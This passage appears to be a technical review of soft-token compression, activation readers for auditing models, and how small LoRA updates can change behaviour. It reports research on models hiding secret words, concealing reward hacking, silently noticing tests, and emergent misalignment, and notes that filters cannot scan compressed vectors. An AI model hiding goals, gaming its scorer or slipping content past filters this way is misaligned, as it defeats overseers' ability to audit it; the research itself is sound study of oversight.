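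Some of that benefit probably comes from practice at the task, because the projector was trained partly on questions and answers. To check this, the researchers trained Mistral with LoRA on the same data, apparently without giving it documents at test time. It averaged 39.8 on four question-answering tests, compared with 37.3 for the original model and 44.6 for xRAG. So about a third of xRAG's gain on these tests may come from practice rather than from reading the documents. On WebQuestions, one of the four, xRAG even scored higher than the model given the full text, by 39.4 to 37.8. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, xRAG achieved only 60% of the gain that the full text provided.

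The researchers also looked at what happens when the search finds a misleading document. With the larger Mixtral model, 75% of previously correct answers stayed correct when the full text was added, compared with about 85% with xRAG. They call this robustness, and give an example in which xRAG answers correctly from the decoder's own knowledge despite a misleading document. But xRAG also corrected fewer of the answers that had been wrong. Both results would be expected if a soft token simply influences the answer less than the full text does. That helps when the document is wrong, but hurts when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date.

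### Training the decoder as well

*Context Embeddings for Efficient Answer Generation in RAG* (Rau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that freezing the decoder limits how well it can use compressed text. Its system, COCOM, uses one language model with LoRA both to compress documents and to answer questions about them. *PISCO* (Louis, Dejean and Clinchant, 2025) uses separate rank-16 adapters for the two jobs and compresses each 128-token passage into 8 soft tokens. It trains both adapters to reproduce answers that a teacher model wrote from the plain-text passages.

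Louis and colleagues compared several systems on five sets of general-knowledge questions. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected phrase.

| System | Trained parts | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRAG | Projector | 128× | 0.40 |
| ICAE | Compressor | 4× | 0.48 |
| COCOM | Compressor and decoder | 16× | 0.61 |
| PISCO | Compressor and decoder | 16× | 0.68 |
| PISCO | Compressor and decoder | 128× | 0.64 |
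| Mistral-7B | None | Full text | 0.71 |

The systems with a trained decoder did best, but other differences may have contributed. ICAE used an older Llama model, xRAG received one document instead of five, and the training data differed. Louis and colleagues ran a more direct test by freezing the decoder in PISCO and keeping the rest of the design, with and without extra pretraining. They call the resulting gap in performance "huge". The compressor also learned to make each soft token represent mostly one part of the passage when the decoder was trained, but not when it was frozen.

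Gating offers a compromise between freezing the decoder and training it. In *ArcAligner* (2026), LoRA acts only at the positions of compressed tokens.

PISCO's small loss of accuracy may overstate how well it reads compressed text, because the comparison doesn't include a test without the document. PISCO scored 0.90 on TriviaQA, against 0.92 for Mistral with the full text, but in the xRAG experiments Mistral answered 57% of TriviaQA correctly with no document. The loss is larger on ParaphraseRC, a set of questions about film plots, where accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.38 with Mistral and from 0.48 to 0.38 with Llama. With a third decoder, Solar, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

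Copying a text and answering questions about it are quite separate skills. Across Louis and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the correlation between how well a model reconstructed a text and how well it later answered questions was only 0.20. Some models copied almost perfectly but were no better at answering. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example of a model ignoring the question. When asked why an admiral's son had left the naval academy, the model reading compressed documents produced a title and an empty content field. With the plain text, it answered that examiners had misjudged his eyesight.

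### How a decoder fills the gaps

A decoder's knowledge of which words are likely to come next doesn't switch off when it reads soft tokens. Let $w$ be a candidate for the next word, $c$ the words written so far and $Z$ the soft tokens. If the soft tokens are treated as imperfect evidence about the text, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid Z, c) \;\propto\; p(w \mid c)\; p(Z \mid w, c)$$

The term $p(w \mid c)$ is the probability of the word from language alone, and $p(Z \mid w, c)$ measures how well the word fits the soft tokens. Suppose a page contains the misspelling "ayreadl". It fits the soft tokens 1,000 times better than "already" does, but "already" is a million times more likely in that sentence. The best guess is still "already", which is 1,000 times more probable than the misspelling overall. Training on ordinary text rewards such guesses because they are nearly always right.

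Knowledge of language gives the decoder little help in predicting names and numbers, such as a house number, so it depends almost entirely on the soft tokens for them. If the soft tokens don't specify the number precisely enough, the decoder still writes one, and a reader can't tell from the text that it was guessed. The probabilities the decoder assigned to the digits might reveal its uncertainty, but they would not reveal that it had corrected a misspelling in the input, because it is confident in the correct spelling.

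### Testing with random text

When text is random, a model loses most of the help it gets from knowing the language. Ge and colleagues compressed three kinds of 512-token text into 128 soft tokens. They made the "patterned" text by replacing each token of a normal passage with the token that follows it in the vocabulary list. The loss is the average per token, and lower is better.

| Text | Loss | BLEU of the copy |
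|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The losses suggest that the decoder used the soft tokens for normal text too, rather than guessing nearly all of it. If the random tokens were drawn evenly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, a decoder with no information would have a loss of about 10.4. The actual loss of 4.55 would then mean that the soft tokens supplied about 8.4 bits per token, or 4,300 bits for the whole passage. Normal text needs far fewer, about 1,650 bits per passage, because Llama's perplexity of 9 to 10 on similar text corresponds to a little over 3 bits per token.

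The soft tokens seem to have carried more information about the random text than they needed to carry for the normal text. The copy still failed because the random text contains about 7,700 bits, and the decoder could not predict the rest from its knowledge of language. Soft tokens need to carry only what the decoder can't predict, which is why compression works well on ordinary prose and badly on unusual text.

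### Compressing text into pictures

In *optical compression*, software renders text as an image, and a vision encoder turns the image into fewer soft tokens than the text had word tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) represents a page with 64 soft tokens in its Tiny mode, 100 in Small and 256 in Base. Its decoder has 3 billion parameters, with about 570 million active for each token. Wei and colleagues trained the decoder, so their results don't show what a frozen model can read.

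With 64 soft tokens, the system transcribed pages of 600 to 700 text tokens with 96.5% precision. Precision fell to 59.1% on pages of 1,200 to 1,300 text tokens, nearly 20 for each soft token, though only four pages were that long. Wei and colleagues suggest that long pages have more complex layouts and that their text blurs when the software shrinks the image.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much of this precision depends on predictable language. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as images and then altered the text in several ways. The table gives precision in percent.

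| Text on the page | Tiny (64) | Small (100) | Base (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.7 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings of letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The system relies more on guessing when it has fewer soft tokens. Shuffling the letters in 10% of words lowered accuracy by 11 points in Tiny mode, so the system probably got nearly all of those words wrong. In Base mode, which uses more soft tokens, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The mistakes are fluent. The system turned "Squeaker" into "Square", and a scrambled version of "repeated" into "expected", which fits the sentence but matches neither the letters on the page nor the original word.

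Liang and colleagues conclude that language inflates the system's accuracy by 60–80%, but random strings exaggerate the effect. A string of six random letters in mixed case carries about 34 bits, while an English word in context usually carries only a few, so a page of random strings contains much more information to read. The system also used the image, transcribing "EYuoV qUtjpy" as "E'vuol u'qtippy", which gets both words wrong but keeps many of their letters.

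Heavy compression isn't the only cause either. On random strings, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. PaddleOCR-v5, which has separate stages for finding and recognising text, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the random text was legible.

Liang and colleagues have weaker support for their conclusion that compression destroys the meaning of the text. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-OCR got only about 20% of four-option questions about the pages right, but its decoder scored only 27.7% with the uncompressed text, barely above chance. It seems to be bad at answering questions whether or not the text is compressed, which is unsurprising for a model that had no instruction training.

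They also rendered increasingly long parts of a story, each as a single image. At 2,500 tokens, Base mode reproduced the opening almost perfectly, but changed the character Lin Mian to Lin Man and Xingfu Road to Yingxiu Road. At 3,000 tokens, it replaced the opening with an invented sentence about the growth of the internet. By 8,500 tokens, the output was meaningless. One could spread the text over several images, so this isn't a limit on optical compression in general. But the names changed before the output visibly broke down, and names are often the details a reader most needs to be correct.

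### Consequences for oversight

These results are direct evidence that fluent output doesn't show that a model read its input. Someone checking a summary of a compressed contract, for instance, can't tell from the wording whether a date came from the document or was guessed. Blind controls help estimate guessing across a whole test, as they did for images with GLM-5.2, but they don't show which parts of a particular answer are guesses. A more precise check would be to change one fact in a document, such as a date or an amount, and count how often the answer changes with it. Liang and colleagues' absurd substitutions are close to this check for transcription, but none of these studies reports such a count for answers to questions.

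Safety filters that scan prompts for harmful requests or hidden instructions work on words, so they can't scan soft tokens directly. If the operator has the original document, the filter can scan it before compression. Systems like the one in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) compress each document once and store the vectors for later use, so the scan has to happen when the document is compressed. That scan doesn't protect against someone altering the stored vectors later.

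A filter could instead scan text that the decoder reconstructs from the soft tokens, but it may miss the original wording because the decoder tends to replace unusual text with something more likely. Reconstruction is worst for random text, which coded instructions and passwords closely resemble.

Some soft tokens can be inspected more directly. PISCO's soft tokens are final-layer vectors from a language model, so the matrix that normally scores the next word can also be applied to them. Louis and colleagues did this for a short text about the spirit pisco and found most of the text's words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for its soft tokens. A filter could search such a list for suspicious words. But the list doesn't preserve word order, so the filter might not distinguish an instruction from a warning against following it. Louis and colleagues demonstrate the method only on sample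 texts, and none of these studies measures how much harmful content a filter would catch.

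## Can a decoder be taught to read a model's internal activations?

*Activations*, the vectors that pass between a decoder's layers, are as hard to inspect as soft tokens. They can hold information that never appears in the model's output, such as a guess about the user or a secret the model was trained to withhold. An *activation reader* is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

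The setup resembles the one for images, but the model under study, called the *target model*, replaces the vision encoder. A researcher runs the target model on a prompt, copies the vectors from one layer and inserts them at placeholder positions in the decoder's prompt, next to a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?". The decoder is usually a copy of the target model with LoRA added. The vectors then already have the right width, so the system doesn't need a projector, and LoRA alone adapts the decoder to them.

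Getting training data is the harder problem, because nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means, as people can with photographs.

### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by controlling what went into the activations. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary user message, and used OpenAI's o1-preview to write questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. The decoder learned to give those answers from the target model's activations. In part of the training, it received only the activations from the user message, so that it couldn't copy the instruction directly. Those activations still contain traces of the instruction because the target model attends to it while processing the message.

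The dataset has 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the target model, Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0, in place of the placeholders' word vectors. They chose this pair after trying 25 combinations. They argue that middle layers carry the most meaning, and that inserting the activations early gives the decoder more layers in which to process them. They applied LoRA with rank 32 to both attention and MLPs.

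In the main test, a hidden instruction told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or characters. The reader received only the activations from the user's messages, which were generic requests. For comparison, GPT-4 received the text of the whole conversation, including the target model's replies. The reader's accuracy at identifying the persona was 2.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's on an easy list and 18.7 points higher on a harder list of only scientists. Accuracy on the harder list was 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model and 92% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

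So the activations supplied information that was missing from the visible conversation. But that information was text in the target model's prompt, which anyone running the model can usually look up. A safety audit would benefit more from a decoder that can find information stored only in the target model's weights.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested readers on that kind of information, after training them on about a million examples of three kinds:

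- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, taken from the LatentQA data
- 336,000 yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the place the activations came from, which need no human labels

They insert the vectors at layer 1, and add them to the reader's own vectors instead of replacing those. If $h$ is the reader's vector at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation, the new vector is

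$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations from different depths of the target model arrive at the same scale. Replacing the vectors at layer 1, as a LatentQA-style reader does, made activation lengths grow 100,000-fold during training.

The LoRA adapter has rank 64 and covers all linear layers, adding about 175 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. Training took 10 hours on one GPU. The reader and the target model share one copy of the weights, with the adapter on for the reader and off for the target. A version for Claude Haiku 3.5 used full retraining instead of LoRA.

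For the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The reader had trained only on activations from the original model, before the secret was added, so it could not have learned the word in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another set, the secret was a coded instruction in the prompt, and the reader scored 59% against 52% for the best earlier method. A simple method that ignores activations is to have the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is". The reader beat this on two of three tasks.

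With a score of 21%, the decoder still got about four out of five answers wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say that their decoders often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty.

They also tested six models fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad medical, financial or sports advice. They gave the reader the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless prompt, and an auditing agent used the reader's descriptions to try to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which means it found the topic but didn't notice that the advice was bad. It scored roughly the same with an existing method. Higher scores may not have been possible, because five of the six models behaved almost normally on other topics.

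### One reader for several models

Each of these decoders started as a copy of the model whose activations it reads. Reading a different model's activations is much harder. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used the LatentQA method to train Ministral-8B to read Llama's activations. Depending on the topic, it answered 0–20% of factual questions correctly, while a Llama decoder answered 41–84%.

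*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) deals with this by bringing back the projector, which is modelled on the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and turns a single activation into several soft tokens. The researchers first train only the projector, keeping the decoder frozen, until the decoder can reproduce the text that led to the activation. They then train the projector and a rank-64 LoRA together on questions about the text. To read another model, they keep the LoRA fixed and train only a new projector.

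The table gives BERTScore, a measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. Higher is better.

| Reader | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, reading its own model | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Universal, Qwen3-4B with reused LoRA | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |

Reusing the LoRA did not lower the score for Qwen's activations, but for Llama's it lowered the score below those of both earlier methods, though those methods had the advantage of reading their own model's activations. Reuse also saves less training than it might seem to, because the projector must be retrained for every new model and every layer of interest. In the default design, the projector has 241 million parameters and the LoRA has 132 million.

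In the study's blind control, the LoRA stayed on but the decoder received no activation. The decoder did fairly well on classification questions but much worse on facts and summaries. This suggests that the LoRA mostly learned what a typical answer looks like, while the specific content came through the projector. That would also explain why the LoRA carries over from one model to another.

But all the questions are about text the target model had processed. Good scores show that a decoder can recover this text from an activation, and an auditor usually has the text already.

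### Training without labels

Training on questions and answers requires knowing the answers, so it covers only properties that researchers can plant or look up. *Cycle consistency* works without known answers, much like checking a translation by translating it back. One model turns an activation into text, a second model turns the text back into an activation, and the error is the difference between the original activation and the reconstructed one.

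Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The second model, which reconstructs the activation from the first model's description, can learn by ordinary backpropagation. Gradients do not pass through the first model's choice of words, so that model learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Both models start with supervised training on summaries of the text before the activation. Without that start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After supervised training alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the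 variation between activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so nothing directly requires the text to be true or even readable. There was little sign, however, that the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The descriptions contained many false statements about the prompt, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. They were usually right about the theme but less reliable on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This analysis covers only statements about the prompt, which anyone can check. It doesn't measure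 how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal reasoning, which an auditor wants to learn about.

Even so, the descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before both the reply and the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

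Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test without saying so. Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned it in its output. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model "believes" it is in a test.

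### Does the reader only guess?

The reader can answer a question correctly without finding the answer in the activation. Suppose the target model processes a sentence about LeBron James, and someone asks the reader which sport this person plays. If the reader can recover the name from the activation, it can answer "basketball" from its own knowledge, even if the target model never represented the sport. Researchers call recovering the prompt from activations *text inversion*. In other cases, the reader may be able to infer the answer from the wording of the question alone.

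Li and colleagues tested this objection with questions like the LeBron James one, which earlier studies had used to show that readers work. They gave the prompt and the question as plain text to an ordinary copy of Llama, with no activations. It scored 64% on average, the same as the LatentQA reader. With Ministral, the plain-text version scored 68% and the reader 61%. They then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and passed only the reconstruction to ordinary Llama, which again scored about 64%. Scores on these questions therefore can't show that a reader does more than recover the prompt.

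For a harder test, they fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people and then took activations from prompts that named those people. The facts came in three versions:

- When a person's country fitted the name, the reader got 72% of countries right.
- When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, this fell to 3%.
- When the names, countries and foods were all made up, the reader scored zero on every question, though the target model had learned the facts.

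With the shuffled facts, the reader's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the facts to the reader instead of the target model. The reader then got 12–45% of answers right, though the target model's activations did not contain the facts. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher scores are hard to explain that way.

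Pan and colleagues accept that their reader may hallucinate. They argue that it could not do so well on reading tasks if it were only inventing answers, but the plain-text results undermine this argument for factual questions. Their second argument is that the reader can be used to steer the target model. They choose an answer, such as that the assistant is a rogue chemist, and adjust the target model's weights until the reader would give it. After such training, Llama complied with all 30 harmful requests in a test, compared with none before. This shows that the reader's answers depend on the activations in a way that matters for behaviour, but not that its answers about an unaltered model are right.

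Karvonen and colleagues replied with new experiments. They rebuilt the test with invented people, because the original data wasn't public, and used the shuffled kind of facts. Their readers got about 14% right for open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They also point out that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the reader is bad. In a related dataset, a simple classifier that Li and colleagues had trained directly on the activations got only 25%, so the facts may barely be present in the vectors. Still, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so asking a model works far better than reading its activations, provided it will answer.

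The secret-word results are better evidence against the objection. The word was in neither the prompt nor the reader's training, so the reader could get it only from the activations or, rarely, by guessing. Activation readers can therefore convey information that the prompt alone would not give, though these results don't show how often they do so on realistic tasks.

### Tests on safety-relevant tasks

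*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports independent tests of the released readers for Qwen3, and most of the results are discouraging. In one experiment, the target model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The researchers found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its responses to both versions. Because the wording was identical, the reader could distinguish the two cases only from the activations. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 pairs. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems, and never correctly identified what was missing from the incomplete ones.

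Other answers were made up or too vague to check. When the researchers asked for the result of a sum before the target model had written it, the reader gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. On another set of questions, a judge model classified about half of the reader's answers as vague or generic.

The reader could sometimes explain why the target model was about to change course in its reasoning, at points where the preceding text didn't make this obvious. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% were also answers that a language model couldn't work out from the text. The same test with only the nearby words and no activations gave no correct answers in 181 attempts. The reader also detected a small push towards talking like a pirate before the change showed in the target model's output.

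The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes much of the apparent success to text inversion, because most of the training consists of predicting nearby words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to fix this by training on text the target model wrote and on questions an oracle can't answer through text inversion. It reports modest but statistically significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness.

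### What a wrong reading costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor asks whether a model has a hidden goal, and the reader answers yes. Write $H$ for the model having such a goal and $Y$ for the answer yes. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the answer are

$$\frac{P(H \mid Y)}{P(\text{not } H \mid Y)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid H)}{P(Y \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If 5 models in 100 have a hidden goal, and the reader answers yes for 80% of those and 20% of the others, it flags 4 models correctly and 19 wrongly, so only about one flag in six is correct. If the reader answers yes equally often in both cases, its answer gives no information about whether a model has a hidden goal. The experiment with missing information came close to this.

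A false alarm wastes time and could lead a developer to delay or retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it. An invented detail can be worse than a vague answer because investigators may pursue it. Checking descriptions against other evidence can limit the damage. In the case of the Russian replies, the researchers searched the training data for the cause that the description suggested.

A missed secret may cost more, because the model can go into use with its hidden behaviour intact. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that a reader can learn to miss exactly what an auditor is looking for. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without stating it, then trained a separate reader on the activations of each copy. For the models with the strongest secret-word training, the results were:

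| Reader trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| The model with the same secret | 35% |

A simple classifier could still find the secret word in the reader's own internal vectors, but the reader didn't output it. The reader plausibly learned to ignore the word because it was present in the activations throughout training but almost never helped answer a training question. The 94% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues got, probably in part because these models were trained only on the secret-word game, while theirs had 90% ordinary chat mixed in.

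*Activation oracles significantly underperform* also reports that readers are much less effective when they can be trained only on the model that already has the hidden behaviour. An auditor may face this limit because they may have no clean original to train a reader on.

This problem may be smaller for cycle-consistent readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized one from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with this reader could find the cause of its behavior without access to the training data. Because the reader started with the altered model's weights, it also had that model's knowledge, and some of what it reported may have come from that knowledge and not from the activation. This hardly matters for finding a hidden goal, since the knowledge belongs to the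 model under audit either way, but it does matter if the auditor wants to know what the model was computing at a particular moment. The choice of layer also mattered, as a reader for a later layer never mentioned the scoring model.

Checking two readers against each other has limited value. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a cycle-consistent reader with an Activation Oracle on the same activations and found that their answers shared only a minority of their concepts. Each reader may be describing a different part of what the vector contains, so disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

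A blind control, in which the reader answers without any activations, is easy to run and more informative. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers asked a reader what Qwen3 was hiding about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The reader revealed a good deal when given Qwen3's activations, but it revealed censored information even more readily without them, so its answers can't count as evidence about Qwen3's internal state. The researchers think training the reader had partly undone Qwen3's own censorship.

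## Does a small update mean a small change in behaviour?

The LoRA in UIPress has 7.7 million parameters, about 0.1% as many as the decoder. This does not mean that 99.9% of the model stays as it was, or that behaviour unrelated to webpages, such as refusing harmful requests, will hardly change.

The first half of this argument is wrong because the product $BA$ has a value for every entry of the matrix it is added to. UIPress's 7.7 million parameters therefore change all 755 million weights in the query and value projections, or about 9% of the decoder. More fundamentally, the second half fails because the number of parameters in an update doesn't determine how large the update is or how much the model's behaviour depends on the weights it changes.

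### Rank, size and direction

Any LoRA update can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The rank of the update limits only the number of pieces. The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ have length one, so the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of piece $k$. For an input $x$, this piece adds $\sigma_k (v_k^\top x)\,u_k$ to the layer's output. Its effect on behaviour depends on $\sigma_k$, on how large a component typical inputs have along $v_k$, and on how later layers respond to a change along $u_k$.

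A low rank can even make an update stronger. Suppose we add 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This update has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is about 4.1. If we give each 0.001 a random sign instead, the entries are just as large, but the update has full rank and its largest singular value is only about 0.13. For inputs of the same size, the largest change the rank-one update can make to the output is therefore about 32 times as large.

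Training also moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, rather than at random, and the model's output depends on those directions.

Theoretical work also suggests that the size of an update matters separately from its rank. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified model of attention with a low-rank change to its weights. The analysis suggests a fairly sharp transition between remembering and forgetting as the size of the change grows, and another as the network gets deeper.

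### A rank-one update that switches languages

A small example shows how one direction can control a visible behaviour. Suppose the vectors in a decoder have three entries. The first is 1 for every prompt. The second is positive for prompts about cooking and negative for prompts about sport. The third is the log-odds that the decoder answers in English rather than French. The frozen matrix leaves vectors unchanged.

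A question about cooking has the vector $(1, 3, 2)$, so the probability of an English answer is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Now add the update

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update multiplies the first entry of the input by −5 and adds the result to the third entry. The vector becomes $(1, 3, -3)$, and the probability of English falls to 5%. The update also lowers the log-odds of English by 5 for every other prompt, because the first entry is always 1. The topic entry hasn't changed, so the answers may be as good as before. A multiple-choice test that scores only the chosen letter could fail to detect the change.

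An update of the same rank can also switch the language of the answer for only some topics. If $A$ is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the last entry of $B$ is −1, the log-odds for the cooking question become $2 - 3 = -1$, which favours French. For a question about sport with the vector $(1, -3, 2)$, they rise to 5, so the answer is almost certainly in English. Someone who tested the model only on sport would not see the switch to French.

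The strength of the update matters too. If we multiply the first update by $s$, the log-odds are $2 - 5s$. As $s$ increases, the weights change gradually, but a decoder that always picks the more likely language switches abruptly from English to French when $s$ passes 0.4.

In a decoder with vectors 4,096 wide, a rank-one update like this to one square matrix has 8,192 parameters, about a millionth of the total in an 8-billion-parameter model. Real decoders don't keep the language of the answer in a single entry, but a direction in the vector space can play the same role.

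### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence against the idea that a small update means a small change in behaviour comes from models trained on one narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the text never mentioned. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

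Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, say for a class. So neither the amount of training nor the programming format can explain the result, and the flawed code isn't enough to cause it by itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers.

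The effect doesn't need a large update. In 2025, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues report that the effect persisted with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the model learned the directions responsible for the effect within a narrow window of training steps.

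Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. They used either a single rank-one adapter with $\alpha = 256$, which gives a multiplier $\alpha/r$ of 256, or rank-32 adapters on all target modules with $\alpha = 64$, which gives a multiplier of 2. A rank-one adapter has few parameters, but a high $\alpha$ can multiply its update by a large factor.

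Rao and colleagues also found that the details of the data matter a great deal. In their first runs, 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to remove most of the misbehaviour, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, training on bad advice could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked sudden turns in the adapter's direction to the onset of misalignment, but in their experiments these turns did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

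The misbehaviour doesn't spread evenly either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts from real chats was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

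Some of this correlation comes from the method, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. But the pattern held across many layers, and it suggests that a developer should test an adapted model on prompts close to the training data as well as on unrelated ones.

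These experiments show that a small update can cause a large change in behaviour. They don't show that training an adapter on image captions will make a model hostile, because in every experiment the data that caused the change was harmful or misleading in some way, and harmless code had no such effect.

They also show that refusals and broader misbehaviour can change separately. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Rao and colleagues likewise saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a model's behaviour is unchanged.

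### When low rank does limit the damage

The argument from size is partly right, because LoRA often preserves more of a model's other abilities than full retraining does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, applying LoRA to all the attention and MLP matrices. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, which the table gives in percent.

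| Training data | Full retraining | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, unstructured | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Code, questions and answers | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 |
| Mathematics, unstructured | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 |

LoRA preserved 7 to 10 points more after training on code, but less than a point more after training on mathematics. Lower ranks caused less forgetting than higher ones.

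LoRA also tended to learn less. After training on 20 billion tokens of code with LoRA, the model solved 22.4% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 26.3% after full retraining. But weaker learning can't fully explain why LoRA forgot less. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA matched full retraining on HumanEval and still forgot less.

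LoRA can still cause a lot of forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered performance outside the training domain.

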